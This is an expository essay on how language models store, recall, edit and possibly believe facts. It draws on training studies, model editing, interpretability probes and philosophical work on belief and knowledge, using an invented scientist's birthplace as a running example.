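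A hint much smaller than an article can also help. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open-weight models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On questions whose answers were at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token made every model less accurate.

The first token also narrows the possible answers. If a question about Fenwick's birthplace supplies "Sz", Model 0 could easily answer "Szeged", the largest Hungarian city beginning with those letters.

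To allow for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions whose answers were of the same type, such as two cities. They gave the model the first token of each question's own answer and, separately, the first token of its partner's answer. They compared cases in which the model had assigned the two tokens about equal probability beforehand and the right token was not among its likely choices. If the first token served only as a hint, the model should continue from either token with equal confidence. The four models they tested continued more confidently from the right token on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that the models had stored something about some of the answers, but the preference is modest, and many of the corrected errors could still be guesses.

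The researchers also checked whether the models could reach the same answers through written reasoning. Llama with 8 billion weights was right in at least one of 16 attempts for 77% of the errors that the first token had corrected, but also for 59% of all its errors, so the overlap is only somewhat greater than expected by chance. One success in 16 attempts is also a much easier standard than the one used by Calderon and colleagues, who required more than half.

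In many of the errors, the right first token ranked close behind the model's first choice. When it ranked second to fifth, supplying it corrected about two thirds of the errors. When it ranked below the top thousand, supplying it corrected fewer than a third.

### Varied and repeated wording

How easily a model can recall a fact also depends on how many different ways the training text states it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on invented biographies and found that recall improved when the biographies used more varied wording. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis reproduced the effect in *Facts in Stats* (2025), using a much simpler setting where they could control the variety exactly.

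One experiment used 100 pairs of tokens as facts, with ten background patterns standing in for different wordings. Small four-layer models were trained on each fact in one to nine of the patterns, then tested on recalling it in patterns where it had not appeared. All the models eventually recalled the facts perfectly in familiar patterns. Some of those trained with the least variety still failed in unfamiliar patterns however long they trained, though this depended on how the patterns differed. Greater variety slowed learning at first, so a moderate amount worked best when training was short.

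Varying how a fact is written in training helps a model only with the features that vary. Berglund and colleagues used 30 wordings of each fact, all in the same order, and the models still failed when the question reversed that order. The wording of the question seems to matter less for large models. Calderon and colleagues made 104 statistical comparisons between close and casual wordings and found no significant difference in the share of questions that models passed. The overall shares could be equal even if models passed on different facts with each wording.

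In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) compared varied and repeated wording more directly. They fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion weights on invented facts, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, some models trained on the same statement in two formats, while others trained on 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

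After training on the repeated statement, models could often state a fact but not use it. Asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, a model might reply that the metal melts below −10 °C but not conclude that the vessel would melt. After repeated statements, the share of answers that at least stated the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. After varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points.

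Repeating the training for 192 steps instead of 24 did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact. Training for the same 192 steps on 24 varied prompts, which only asked for the fact or restated it, reduced the difference from 27.4 points to 5.4. The models could therefore learn to use a fact without seeing examples of its use.

O'Neill and colleagues then trained models on twenty facts in turn and tested them on the first nineteen. Models trained on repeated statements answered 1% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples. A further experiment showed that the difference depended on how the later facts were taught. Using varied examples for ten later facts raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while using them for the earlier fact itself had no clear effect. Repeating a statement seems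 to have harmed recall of other facts more than recall of the fact it stated. This may be partly because repeated statements changed the weights more than varied examples did.

The models retained traces of the facts they had forgotten. In 54 cases where a model could no longer correctly answer any question about a fact, the statement of the fact kept a median of 69% of the log probability it had gained in training. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. These cases resemble the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues reported, but O'Neill and colleagues did not show that any prompt could recover the forgotten answers. They also trained on one fact at a time, and most of the facts contradicted what the models had already learned, so forgetting may work differently in ordinary pretraining.

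Models trained on a repeated statement still did well immediately afterwards on questions that asked for the fact directly, even in new words. Later training might also make a fact easier to recall. Calderon and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that training after pretraining teaches models to make better use of what they have stored. If so, the finished chatbot could recall more from ten identical copies of a newspaper profile of Fenwick than Model 10 could straight after pretraining.

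## Whether a fact is a separate item in the weights

When a model is trained on a passage that gives Fenwick's birthplace, the training adjusts weights that the model also uses for everything else. The fact isn't added like a card to a card index, where someone could find, read and remove it without disturbing the other cards. Some philosophers have argued that a network of this kind has no beliefs, since nothing inside it corresponds to any one belief.

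### Beliefs one at a time

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) made this argument about human minds in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They started from how people ordinarily talk about belief. For example, we might say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator.

We also assume that a belief can influence what someone thinks or does on one occasion and not on another. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. If he concludes the butler is lying, he may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and we assume there is a right answer about which. Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions propositional modularity: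 beliefs are separate states, each has a meaning, and each can cause other beliefs and actions.

They then trained a small network to classify 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fleas", as true or false. It had 16 input units, four units in the middle and one output unit. They trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and the researchers could find no part of the second that stood for the new statement, as an extra card would in a card index.

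Every weight helped with many statements, so Ramsey and colleagues argued that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used its representation of a particular statement on a particular occasion. Sharing weights also helped the first network correctly accept "Cats have legs", which was not among its training statements, presumably because it had learned that dogs have legs and that cats resemble dogs in other ways.

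They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, doesn't exist. They took no position on whether it does. We do know that a language model is a network with shared weights. But the argument also requires that the units inside the network have no clear meaning of their own, and that the network is an alternative to the psychological description rather than the mechanism that implements it.

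### Three replies

The argument became the most widely debated of its kind, according to *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. One reply is that facts might be separate in a way that nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system could still delete exactly that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that networks might contain a hidden arrangement like this, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought their critics had to show that such an arrangement was likely.

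Another reply identifies a belief with the pattern of activity that a statement produces in the network. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last longer than these patterns. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a pattern of activity exists only while the network is processing the statement.

A third reply is therefore that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that dispositions last, but saw no way to say that one disposition contributed to a given answer while another played no part, as can happen with Clouseau's beliefs.

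In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) draws a similar distinction for AI systems. Beliefs that a network isn't currently using would be in its weights, and its current judgements in its activity. He holds that a network can have beliefs without being designed around them. In the same way, a car has a top speed although no part of the car is its top speed. If so, a belief doesn't need its own component, but this doesn't explain how one belief could be active while another is idle.

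### A memory made by adding

A small mathematical example shows that facts can share every weight and still be separable, though it leaves out most of what happens in a real model.

Represent each question by a list of numbers called a key, and each answer by a list called a value. Treat these lists as arrows of length one, with the arrows for different answers at right angles. To store a fact, multiply every number in the value $v$ by every number in the key $k$, which gives a grid of numbers written $vk^{\mathsf T}$. The memory is the sum of these grids, with each fact added once per occurrence:

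$$W = \sum_i n_i\, v_i k_i^{\mathsf T}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of occurrences of fact $i$. Asking the question with key $k$ means multiplying the memory by that key:

$$Wk = \sum_i n_i\,(k_i \cdot k)\, v_i$$

The overlap $k_i \cdot k$ is 1 if the two keys are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the memory contains only two facts. The first is Fenwick's birthplace, which occurs $n$ times. The second is the birthplace of Orsolya Bánki, an invented actress born in Budapest, which occurs 1,000 times. Their keys overlap by 0.05, perhaps because the two people share a first name. A question about Fenwick gives "Szeged" a score of $n$ and "Budapest" a score of $1{,}000 \times 0.05 = 50$.

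| Occurrences of Fenwick's birthplace | Score for Szeged | Score for Budapest | Top answer |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | Budapest |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | Budapest |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | Budapest |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | Szeged |

Each occurrence adds the same amount to the score for "Szeged", but the answer changes suddenly. If softmax turns the two scores into probabilities, "Szeged" has a probability below 1% at 45 occurrences, 50% at 50 and above 99% at 55. Ten occurrences leave a trace ten times as strong as one, but both give the same wrong answer. Without Bánki's fact in the memory, a single occurrence would put "Szeged" first.

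In general, every number in the grid mixes the two facts. Subtracting $n\,vk^{\mathsf T}$ for Fenwick's birthplace would still remove that fact completely and leave Bánki's exactly as it was. We can also say how much each fact contributed to an answer. When Fenwick's birthplace has 1,000 occurrences, her passages contribute 1,000 to "Szeged" and Bánki's contribute 50 to "Budapest", so both facts affect the answer, but hers matters far more. Shared weights alone therefore don't make Ramsey and colleagues' question senseless, though the answer may be an amount rather than a yes or no.

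Removing the fact this way requires knowing its key, value and count. The grid isn't enough to determine them, because other sets of keys and values can add up to the same numbers. Experiments would have to show whether anyone can work out the equivalent for a trained language model.

### How far trained models resemble the example

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) used sums like this one, but without the counts, to study transformers. Most current language models are built on this type of network. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

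Nichani and colleagues gave the keys random directions. Random keys made of $d$ numbers typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$, so an overlap of 0.05 corresponds to keys of 400 numbers. At most 400 such keys can all be at right angles to one another. If the keys are allowed to overlap slightly, the facts interfere with one another, but the number that fit grows roughly in proportion to how many numbers the grid contains, here 160,000.

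They also proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts in either its attention layer or its feed-forward layer, and they trained small models that could use more of one kind of storage to make up for less of the other. Two models that answer identically could therefore store the same fact in different places.

In a simplified version, the model went through a stage of training in which it ignored the subject of the question. If asked for the capital of France at that stage, it would name a random country's capital. It learns what kind of answer fits before it learns which answer belongs to which subject. Nichani and colleagues left open to what extent larger models store facts this way.

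Ordinary training also doesn't simply add facts together, because it makes smaller adjustments as the model's prediction improves. If "Szeged" has probability $p$, an occurrence raises its score in proportion to $1-p$ and lowers each other answer's score in proportion to that answer's probability. Nichani and colleagues point out that a single training step with a very simple measure of error does produce a sum of the facts. By the same calculation, a fact that appeared $n$ times in that step would be added $n$ times.

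In the example, "Budapest" starts with a probability of almost 100%. Each occurrence would then add about 1 to the score for "Szeged" and take about 1 from the score for "Budapest", so the answer would change after about 25 occurrences instead of 50. Later occurrences would add less and less, and after 1,000 occurrences the score for "Szeged" would be far below 1,000. Training on other text would also reduce some of the gain, as Chang and colleagues found.

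A more basic difference is that a real model also has to learn its keys and values, and all its facts depend on them. Behnia and colleagues studied why their small models failed to recall facts in unfamiliar patterns after training with little variety. They took two layers from a model trained with more variety: the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and the unembedding layer, which turns the final list into scores. Using just one of these layers didn't restore recall, but using both helped, even though the rest of the model still trained on the less varied data. A model may therefore fail to recall Fenwick's birthplace because of layers it uses for every fact, rather than because of anything specific to her.

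### Finding and editing one fact

By the early 2020s, researchers were looking for individual facts inside language models. Geva and colleagues reported in 2021 that parts of the feed-forward layers behave like key-value pairs and respond to recognisable patterns in text, such as mentions of television series or periods of time. Other researchers looked for "knowledge neurons", single units whose activity seemed to make a model more likely to state particular facts.

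Meng and colleagues made the best-known attempt in 2022, which both Chalmers and the philosopher Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describe. In a procedure called causal tracing, they gave a model called GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continued with "Paris". They then corrupted the activity for the tower's name so that the model no longer gave "Paris", and restored the original activity in one place at a time. Restoring the last layer before the output brought the answer back, as expected. Apart from that, restoring feed-forward layers in the middle of the network had the most effect.

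Meng and colleagues then changed the weights in one of those layers so that the tower's name would lead to "Rome". They called the method ROME, for rank-one model editing. "Rank-one" means the edit adds a single grid of the form $vk^{\mathsf T}$, like one term of the sum in the example. The edit also affected related answers, so the model advised flying to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower. Most edits, but not all, carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts unchanged.

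The example shows one way an edit can go wrong. Suppose someone edits the memory that holds 1,000 occurrences of Fenwick's birthplace, so that a question about her gives "Vienna" a score of 1,000 and every other city 0. The simplest edit hardly affects Bánki, whose score for "Budapest" falls from 1,000 to 997.5. But suppose the memory also holds the birthplace of Fenwick's colleague, who was also born in Szeged. His fact occurred ten times, and his key overlaps with Fenwick's by 0.05 but not with Bánki's.

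Before the edit, "Szeged" scores 60 for him, and 50 of that comes from Fenwick's passages. After the edit, "Szeged" scores 10 and "Vienna" scores 50, so the memory gives the wrong city for him. A check that covered only well-known people would miss this error.

Chalmers lists other weaknesses. After the edit, the words "Rome has a tower called" don't lead the model to the Eiffel Tower, and models seem to handle "cheese" and the French "fromage" quite separately. The example is also one-way, because $vk^{\mathsf T}$ maps the key to the value and not back. To change the whole fact, someone might have to find it again for the reversed question and for each language.

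In 2023, Hase and colleagues repeated the work and found that edits in other layers succeeded about as often. The place where causal tracing locates a fact therefore doesn't predict where an edit will work. Budding suggests that the fact may be spread over several layers that do similar work. An edit may also leave the old fact in place. If the new weights favour "Rome" strongly enough, the model will answer "Rome" even though whatever favoured "Paris" is still there.

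Ordinary fine-tuning seems no more precise. In O'Neill and colleagues' 2026 experiments, teaching a model new facts often damaged its recall of earlier ones without erasing them completely. None of these methods reliably left all other facts intact when it changed or removed one.

### Tacit knowledge

Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, in the sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. On his definition, a system tacitly knows a rule only if some structure inside it produces the behaviour that the rule describes. This requires less than explicit knowledge, which a database has when it contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and looks it up. It requires more than behaviour that merely fits a rule. A network that tells cats from dogs might fit both the rule that cats have pointed ears and the rule that cats have slit pupils, and its answers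 alone may not show which feature it uses.

For a fact, the "rule" covers the various ways of asking about it. A model might use one mechanism to answer "Where was Fenwick born?" and to complete "Fenwick is a native of" and "Fenwick's home town is", or it might have memorised each separately, and the answers could be identical either way. Davies's main requirement, causal systematicity, is that one common mechanism must be involved in producing all the answers.

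Editing the model can show whether its answers about Fenwick's birthplace come from a common mechanism or from separately memorised sentences. An edit to a common mechanism should change every answer, while an edit to one memorised sentence should change only that sentence. The distinction matters for Model 1,000, which may have trained on a thousand different sentences or on one sentence a thousand times. In the second case, it could output "Szeged" after that sentence every time and still lack tacit knowledge of her birthplace.

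Davies set two further requirements. The inputs and outputs must have meanings, which words have by convention. Inputs with the same meaning must also share a property that triggers the common mechanism. Davies thought that networks with shared weights fail the second requirement, because the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns only need to be similar. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, which could be enough to trigger the same mechanism. Budding cites the edits that carried over to paraphrases as evidence that this happens.

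However, similarity is a weaker basis than a shared property, because similar keys can mix up different people as well as bring paraphrases together. In the example, the memory returns "Budapest" for Fenwick because Fenwick's key is similar to Bánki's. The argument therefore holds only if paraphrases about one person are much closer to each other than to sentences about anyone else.

Hase and colleagues' result is another reason for caution, as Budding notes. If edits work about equally well in several layers, a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer produced the original answers. A more direct test would disable the supposed mechanism and check whether the model no longer gives "Paris" for any paraphrase about the Eiffel Tower but is otherwise unchanged. The evidence, which Budding calls preliminary, comes from GPT-J, now an old model.

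If models do have such mechanisms, they may store facts separately in the hidden way that Ramsey and colleagues conceded would undermine their argument. Researchers could also test a case like Clouseau's. Suppose a model is trained on one passage that gives Fenwick's birthplace and on others that say she was born in the same city as the chess player Bence Halmos, who was born in Szeged. The researchers could edit the model to give Halmos's birthplace as Pécs, then ask it again where Fenwick was born. If that answer changed too, and the edit had not directly altered the fact about Fenwick, the model was probably relying on what it had learned about Halmos.

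Some philosophers would not call any of this knowledge. They say that knowing the capital of France requires having the concept of a capital. They also say that a person can use a belief in many kinds of situation, while tacit knowledge may work only in a few. Budding leaves that dispute aside, but acknowledges in *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an article in Cursor, the Eindhoven University of Technology news site, that tacit knowledge is a limited form of knowledge.

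### Listing what a model represents

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious aim, propositional interpretability, which is to explain an AI system by the propositions it represents and its attitude to each one, such as believing it, having it as a goal or giving it a probability. Finding concepts isn't enough for this, because a model in which the concepts of Fenwick and Szeged are both active might be representing that she was born there, that she wasn't, or that she once gave a lecture there.

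The ideal result would be a "thought log", a running list of the system's attitudes. The list could never be complete, because a system that believes Fenwick was born in Szeged arguably also believes that either she was born in Szeged or the Moon is made of cheese, and endlessly many similar statements. Chalmers suggests listing only the active or most important attitudes, or letting users search for the ones they want.

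Current methods fall well short of this. Causal tracing tests one fact at a time, and someone has to choose the fact beforehand. Probes, the small classifiers that Gekhman and colleagues used to look for hidden knowledge, can sometimes do more, but they read the situation that the model is currently processing and don't list the facts held in its weights. In a network trained to play the board game Othello, a probe could tell from the network's activity whether a given square held a black piece. When researchers altered the activity to indicate a white piece, the network chose moves that suited a white piece. Another set of probes picked out names and countries in a text and matched those that belonged together, as in "Greg lives in Italy".

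Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express a model's activity using a very large number of units, few of which are active at once. Nobody has to choose in advance which concepts the units will represent. In 2024, researchers applied one with 34 million units to the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and about 100 were active at a time. One unit responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge constantly.

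Just under half of the units seemed to have a recognisable meaning when Claude itself interpreted them. Most of these seem to represent concepts, and a unit for Szeged, for example, wouldn't specify who was born there. Chalmers thinks there can't be a separate unit for every proposition.

A thought log would also need a rule for deciding what a state inside a model represents. Chalmers describes two common principles. One is based on what causes the state, so a unit represents cats if it normally becomes active when there are cats. The other is based on what the state does, so a unit represents cats if it leads the system to talk about cats or look for them.

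In the example with ten occurrences, the two principles give different results. The memory has a score of 10 for "Szeged" because of passages that gave Fenwick's birthplace, so the state has the right kind of cause. But "Budapest" has a score of 50, and the trace makes no noticeable difference to the answer. Many philosophers now combine the two principles, in which case the log's entry for Fenwick would depend on the weight given to each principle.

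## Whether the model believes what it can recall

Suppose someone asks Model 10 in eight separate conversations where Fenwick was born, and it answers "Szeged" in three of them. On the traditional definition of knowledge, the model knows the fact only if it also believes it. Three right answers in eight might mean a weak belief, a belief that the model often fails to express, or no belief. Some philosophers would say that the model had no belief even if all eight answers were right.

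Eight tries are also too few to show how often the model is right. Three correct answers in eight are consistent with any underlying rate from about 9% to 76%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If thousands more tries gave the same rate of three in eight, this sampling uncertainty would be largely gone, and the remaining question would be whether the model believes the fact.

### A text predictor without beliefs

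In an example from *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she asks a chatbot and gets the same answer. She might well remark that they both knew. Shanahan argues that "knew" doesn't mean the same thing for Bob as for the chatbot.

Shanahan begins with the bare model, without the software that turns it into a chatbot. One could say it knows that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The model does the same thing when it follows "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little", which corresponds to no fact about the world. Only the people reading the output treat "Burundi" as a claim that could be true or false. Shanahan accepts that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia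 does, which doesn't require it to know anything.

A whole chatbot is a better candidate for having beliefs, but Shanahan argues separately that something can have beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in light of evidence from the world. Bob can look at a map or ask a neighbour, whereas a simple chatbot can only produce more text. Because this is a condition for having any beliefs at all, the number of passages about Fenwick doesn't affect whether a chatbot meets it. A thousand occurrences make "Szeged" very probable, but they don't give Model 1,000 a way to find out if "Szeged" is wrong.

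Later sceptics, such as Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), are less cautious. In *LLMs don't know anything*, they compare a language model to a map, which does not know the way home, and an abacus, which is not clever at arithmetic. They argue that the knowledge belongs to the people who use these tools to find things out. They add that prediction can't produce an understanding of causes. Someone who watches green, yellow and red light appear in turn on a wall can predict the next colour without realising that the light comes from a traffic light outside.

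Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a model's output as a random walk through a network of tokens, in which the model samples true and false continuations in the same way. In their view, a larger model estimates the probabilities better but comes no closer to having beliefs, and adding a search tool makes its answers more convincing without bringing it closer to knowledge.

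### Replies to the sceptics

The comparison with maps is weaker than it seems, because being useful to someone else doesn't rule out knowledge. People breed and train guide dogs to serve human purposes, but a guide dog can still know the way home. The argument about causes may be right, but it concerns a different kind of knowledge, since a person can know where Fenwick was born without knowing why her parents were there.

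Describing a model's output as a random walk leaves open what happens inside the model. With enough data, someone could also estimate the probability of each word Bob says given the words before it, and that wouldn't show that Bob has no beliefs. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model treats truths and falsehoods alike internally. Gekhman and colleagues found internal signals that ranked right answers above wrong ones, which counts against Quattrociocchi and colleagues' view. But Millière and Buckner report a study by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes trained to recognise true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes had probably picked up on something that often goes with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

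Shanahan's argument about evidence is harder to answer, but it applies only to some systems. He made this explicit in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), after readers had taken him to mean that a model can't have beliefs because it is merely a token predictor. His claim was about when the word "belief" is appropriate. He says it fits most naturally when someone checks whether a pot is full of water, then acts and speaks differently because of what they find. A chatbot that only produces text can't do that. One that takes in images, fetches web pages or runs code comes somewhat closer, and one that controls a robot comes closer still.

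Many chatbots now search the web, so a chatbot built on Model 10 could look up Fenwick's birthplace and correct itself. In 2022 Shanahan was wary of concluding that such a system has beliefs, because when Alice looks something up, much more changes in her than a store of word probabilities. But if the ability to check does give the chatbot beliefs, what it believed about Fenwick before searching would depend on its weights, and so on how many passages gave her birthplace. The number of passages is irrelevant to belief only in systems that fail Shanahan's condition.

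Another worry is that nothing in the model's weights is about Fenwick. Millière and Buckner explain that a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it, and that many philosophers use the state's function to explain how it can misrepresent. A frog's fly-detecting state is in error when a bee sets it off, because evolution selected the state for detecting flies. Pretraining selects states for predicting tokens, which seems to have nothing to do with rivers or cities. Mollo and Millière reply that later training on human ratings rewards factual accuracy, so it can give a model's states the function of tracking the world.

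If so, a model straight from pretraining might represent nothing about Fenwick while the finished chatbot does, even though all ten passages about her birthplace appeared in pretraining. But the people who rated the chatbot's answers probably never saw one about Fenwick, so their ratings could have selected a general mechanism for recalling facts but could hardly have selected the trace of this fact. The reply therefore works only if the trace gets its function from the mechanism that uses it, as a new entry in an address book is about a person because of what address books are for.

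Cappelen and Dever make a positive case for belief, starting from the everyday practice of saying that chatbots answer questions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues more cautiously that this practice gives some reason to attribute beliefs and knowledge to a model, though further evidence could overturn it. The practice gives much less reason to attribute consciousness, which requires more of a system than belief does. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that models show real understanding in limited areas but lack a body, continuous learning and the stable internal states that human understanding depends on.

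Stability is a particular problem for Model 10. Goldstein and Levinstein think that models represent the world, and they reject several sceptical arguments, including the claim that a system trained only on text can't understand anything outside it. But they find the evidence that models have beliefs inconclusive, partly because a model's answers change so much with the prompt. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets four standards for belief-like internal states. These states should be mostly accurate and consistent with one another, one method should be able to read them on any subject, and the model should use them to produce its output. According to Millière and Buckner, no current method of finding beliefs meets all four.

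Friedman and Duede (2026) conclude in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for looking inside models are too fragile to settle the matter, and that researchers should start from what models do. One long-standing theory of belief also starts from behavior.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2002) argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to have most of the dispositions that people associate with that belief. Someone who believes it will tend to say so when asked, go to the fridge when they want a beer, infer that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if the fridge is empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The more of them a person has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say that the person believes it.

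Some exceptions don't count against a belief. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but not tell a thirsty guest because he doesn't want to share it. Schwitzgebel calls this exception excused, since Joe would behave like any other believer once the guest had left.

The account allows for cases between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel describes gradually forgetting the telephone number of his old apartment in Berkeley. At first he could recall it easily. Later it took effort and sometimes didn't come, and by the time of writing he needed a prompt. He expected that he would eventually only be able to pick it out from a list, and then not even that. At the intermediate stages it is misleading to say simply that he believes this was his number, or simply that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel holds that once we have described what he can do and when, there is no further fact about what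 he really believes.

Model 10 could easily be in a similar state. Suppose it completes the opening of Fenwick's profile with "Szeged", picks Szeged from a list of four cities, answers the open question correctly three times in eight, and never produces her name when asked for a hydrologist from Szeged. This is close to Schwitzgebel's position when he needed a prompt for his number. He once knew the number perfectly, whereas the model may never have been able to do better, but on his account belief depends only on present dispositions, not on how they arose. A model that is still learning a fact and one that is losing it could therefore be in the same state of half-belief.

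It matters which cities the five wrong answers name. In one version of the case, the model assigns 37.5% to Szeged, 25% to Budapest and 12.5% each to Pécs, Debrecen and Győr. In another, it assigns 37.5% to Szeged and 62.5% to Budapest. Software outside the network makes the random draw, so one could excuse a wrong draw, like Joe's silence. If the model always gave its most probable answer instead, it would answer "Szeged" every time in the first version, which makes the excuse fairly plausible. In the second version it would answer "Budapest" every time, and it would be odd to excuse an error that the model makes more consistently without the random draw.

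A milder change has the same effect. If the user lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the share of right answers rises to 56% in the first version and falls to 26% in the second. So two models can both be right three times in eight at temperature 1, even though the right answer is the most likely one in the first model and a single wrong answer is more likely in the second.

Schwitzgebel's account also fits the finding that facts carry over poorly between languages. He discusses Pierre, a character invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke, who doesn't realise that "London" and "Londres" are the same city. Pierre says in English that London is ugly and denies it in French, and Schwitzgebel places him between believing and not believing it. A model that can give an invented entity's details in Arabic but not in English has similarly divided dispositions. Schwitzgebel would describe that division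 without going on to decide whether the model believes the details.

The account makes it harder to claim that models believe things, because many of the dispositions are conscious, such as feeling surprise, and Schwitzgebel puts these at the centre of belief. This lets him say that a creature could have beliefs even if it couldn't act on them. A language model may be the reverse case, with the right outputs and no feelings. That wouldn't strictly rule out belief, since no single disposition is necessary, but a large part of the pattern would be missing. If we counted only what a system says, infers and does, Model 1,000 could come close to full belief, and Model 10 would remain in between.

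### Stored representations and degrees of confidence

*Against Dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2018) defends the rival view that a belief is a relation to a mental representation with a sentence-like structure. On this view, the belief causes the dispositions and isn't made up of them. A representationalist can say that Schwitzgebel's telephone number either was or was not in his memory, and that only his ability to retrieve it declined. The view has the advantage of explaining why the dispositions go together. If someone says there is beer in the fridge, looks there and is surprised to find none, a single stored representation would account for all three.

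Applied to Model 10, this reply resembles Calderon and colleagues' distinction between empty shelves and lost keys. If the text of a profile brings out "Szeged" every time and the bare question brings it out three times in eight, one could say that the model has the belief and often fails to retrieve it. But a model's memory may not contain anything that is either there or not there. In the simple memory made by adding, each occurrence just makes the trace stronger. A representationalist would have to say how strong a trace must be to count as a stored belief, and any line would look arbitrary. The dispute among philosophers continues. Schwitzgebel returned to it in 2026 with a chapter called *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*

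Rowbottom (2007), in *"In-Between Believing" and Degrees of Belief*, made a different objection, that Schwitzgebel had not shown that ordinary degrees of belief can't account for his cases. A person can be 60% sure that it will rain, which is an ordinary state between certainty and doubt. Perhaps Model 10 just believes to degree 0.375 that Fenwick was born in Szeged.

Schwitzgebel accepts that low confidence is one way of being in between, but thinks there are others. He imagines a student of Spanish, Ellen, who confidently says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, although she correctly uses words such as "anarquista" as masculine when speaking about men. She is sure of the rule in some situations and would reject it in others, when a counterexample comes to mind, which is different from being 60% sure of it. His telephone number is similar, since he could be certain of it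 with the right prompt and unable to recall it without one.

A defender of degrees could say that Ellen has a definite degree of belief at each moment, and that it changes with her situation. This is reasonable for people, whose state of mind does change when something reminds them of a counterexample. It works less well for what a model retains, because its weights stay the same whatever the question. Suppose we ask two models the question about Fenwick in eight different wordings. One gives "Szeged" a probability of 37.5% for every wording. The other gives it 100% for three wordings and 0% for the other five. Both average 37.5%, but the first is uncertain in the ordinary sense and the second is more like Ellen. A single degree of belief can't distinguish them, so each model needs a separate degree for each wording, and a list of those is close to what Schwitzgebel means by a description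 of its dispositions.

### The unconfident examinee

Some philosophers doubt that knowing requires believing. If they are right, Model 10 might know Fenwick's birthplace even if it has no belief about it. Radford (1966), in *Knowledge—By Examples*, described a man who insists that he has never learned any English history. When questioned, he gives several correct dates, including 1603 for the death of Elizabeth I, but thinks he is guessing. He learned the dates at school and has forgotten doing so. Radford thought that the man didn't believe his answer, because he had no confidence in it, but still knew the date.

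One could reply that he doesn't know it, because he can't tell his answer from a guess. In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2013) asked people without philosophical training about similar stories. In one, a student has studied hard for a history exam, panics when the teacher says that time is nearly up, and writes the correct date while feeling that she is only guessing. Most of those asked whether she knew the date said yes, but well under half of those asked whether she believed it said yes.

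In *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, Rose and Schaffer (2013) thought the wording had misled people. "Believes" can refer to what someone is thinking at the time or to what they have stored in their mind. The panicking student isn't consciously judging that Elizabeth died in 1603, so people say she doesn't believe it. When Rose and Schaffer made clear they were asking about stored belief, people were much more willing to say she had it. If Rose and Schaffer are right, the student's case is consistent with the traditional definition, on which knowing something requires believing it.

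Their answer suggests a test for models. Panic blocks the student's belief, and we assume she would give the date confidently once calm. The form of a question might block a model's recall in a similar way. If Model 10 answers "Szeged" eight times out of eight when it can first write down what it recalls about Fenwick, the bare question was probably the obstacle, and there is some basis for saying that the model believed the fact all along. If it still answers "Szeged" only three times in eight when it reasons in writing, when the question is reworded and when it is given the start of Fenwick's profile, there is no sign of a firmer belief.

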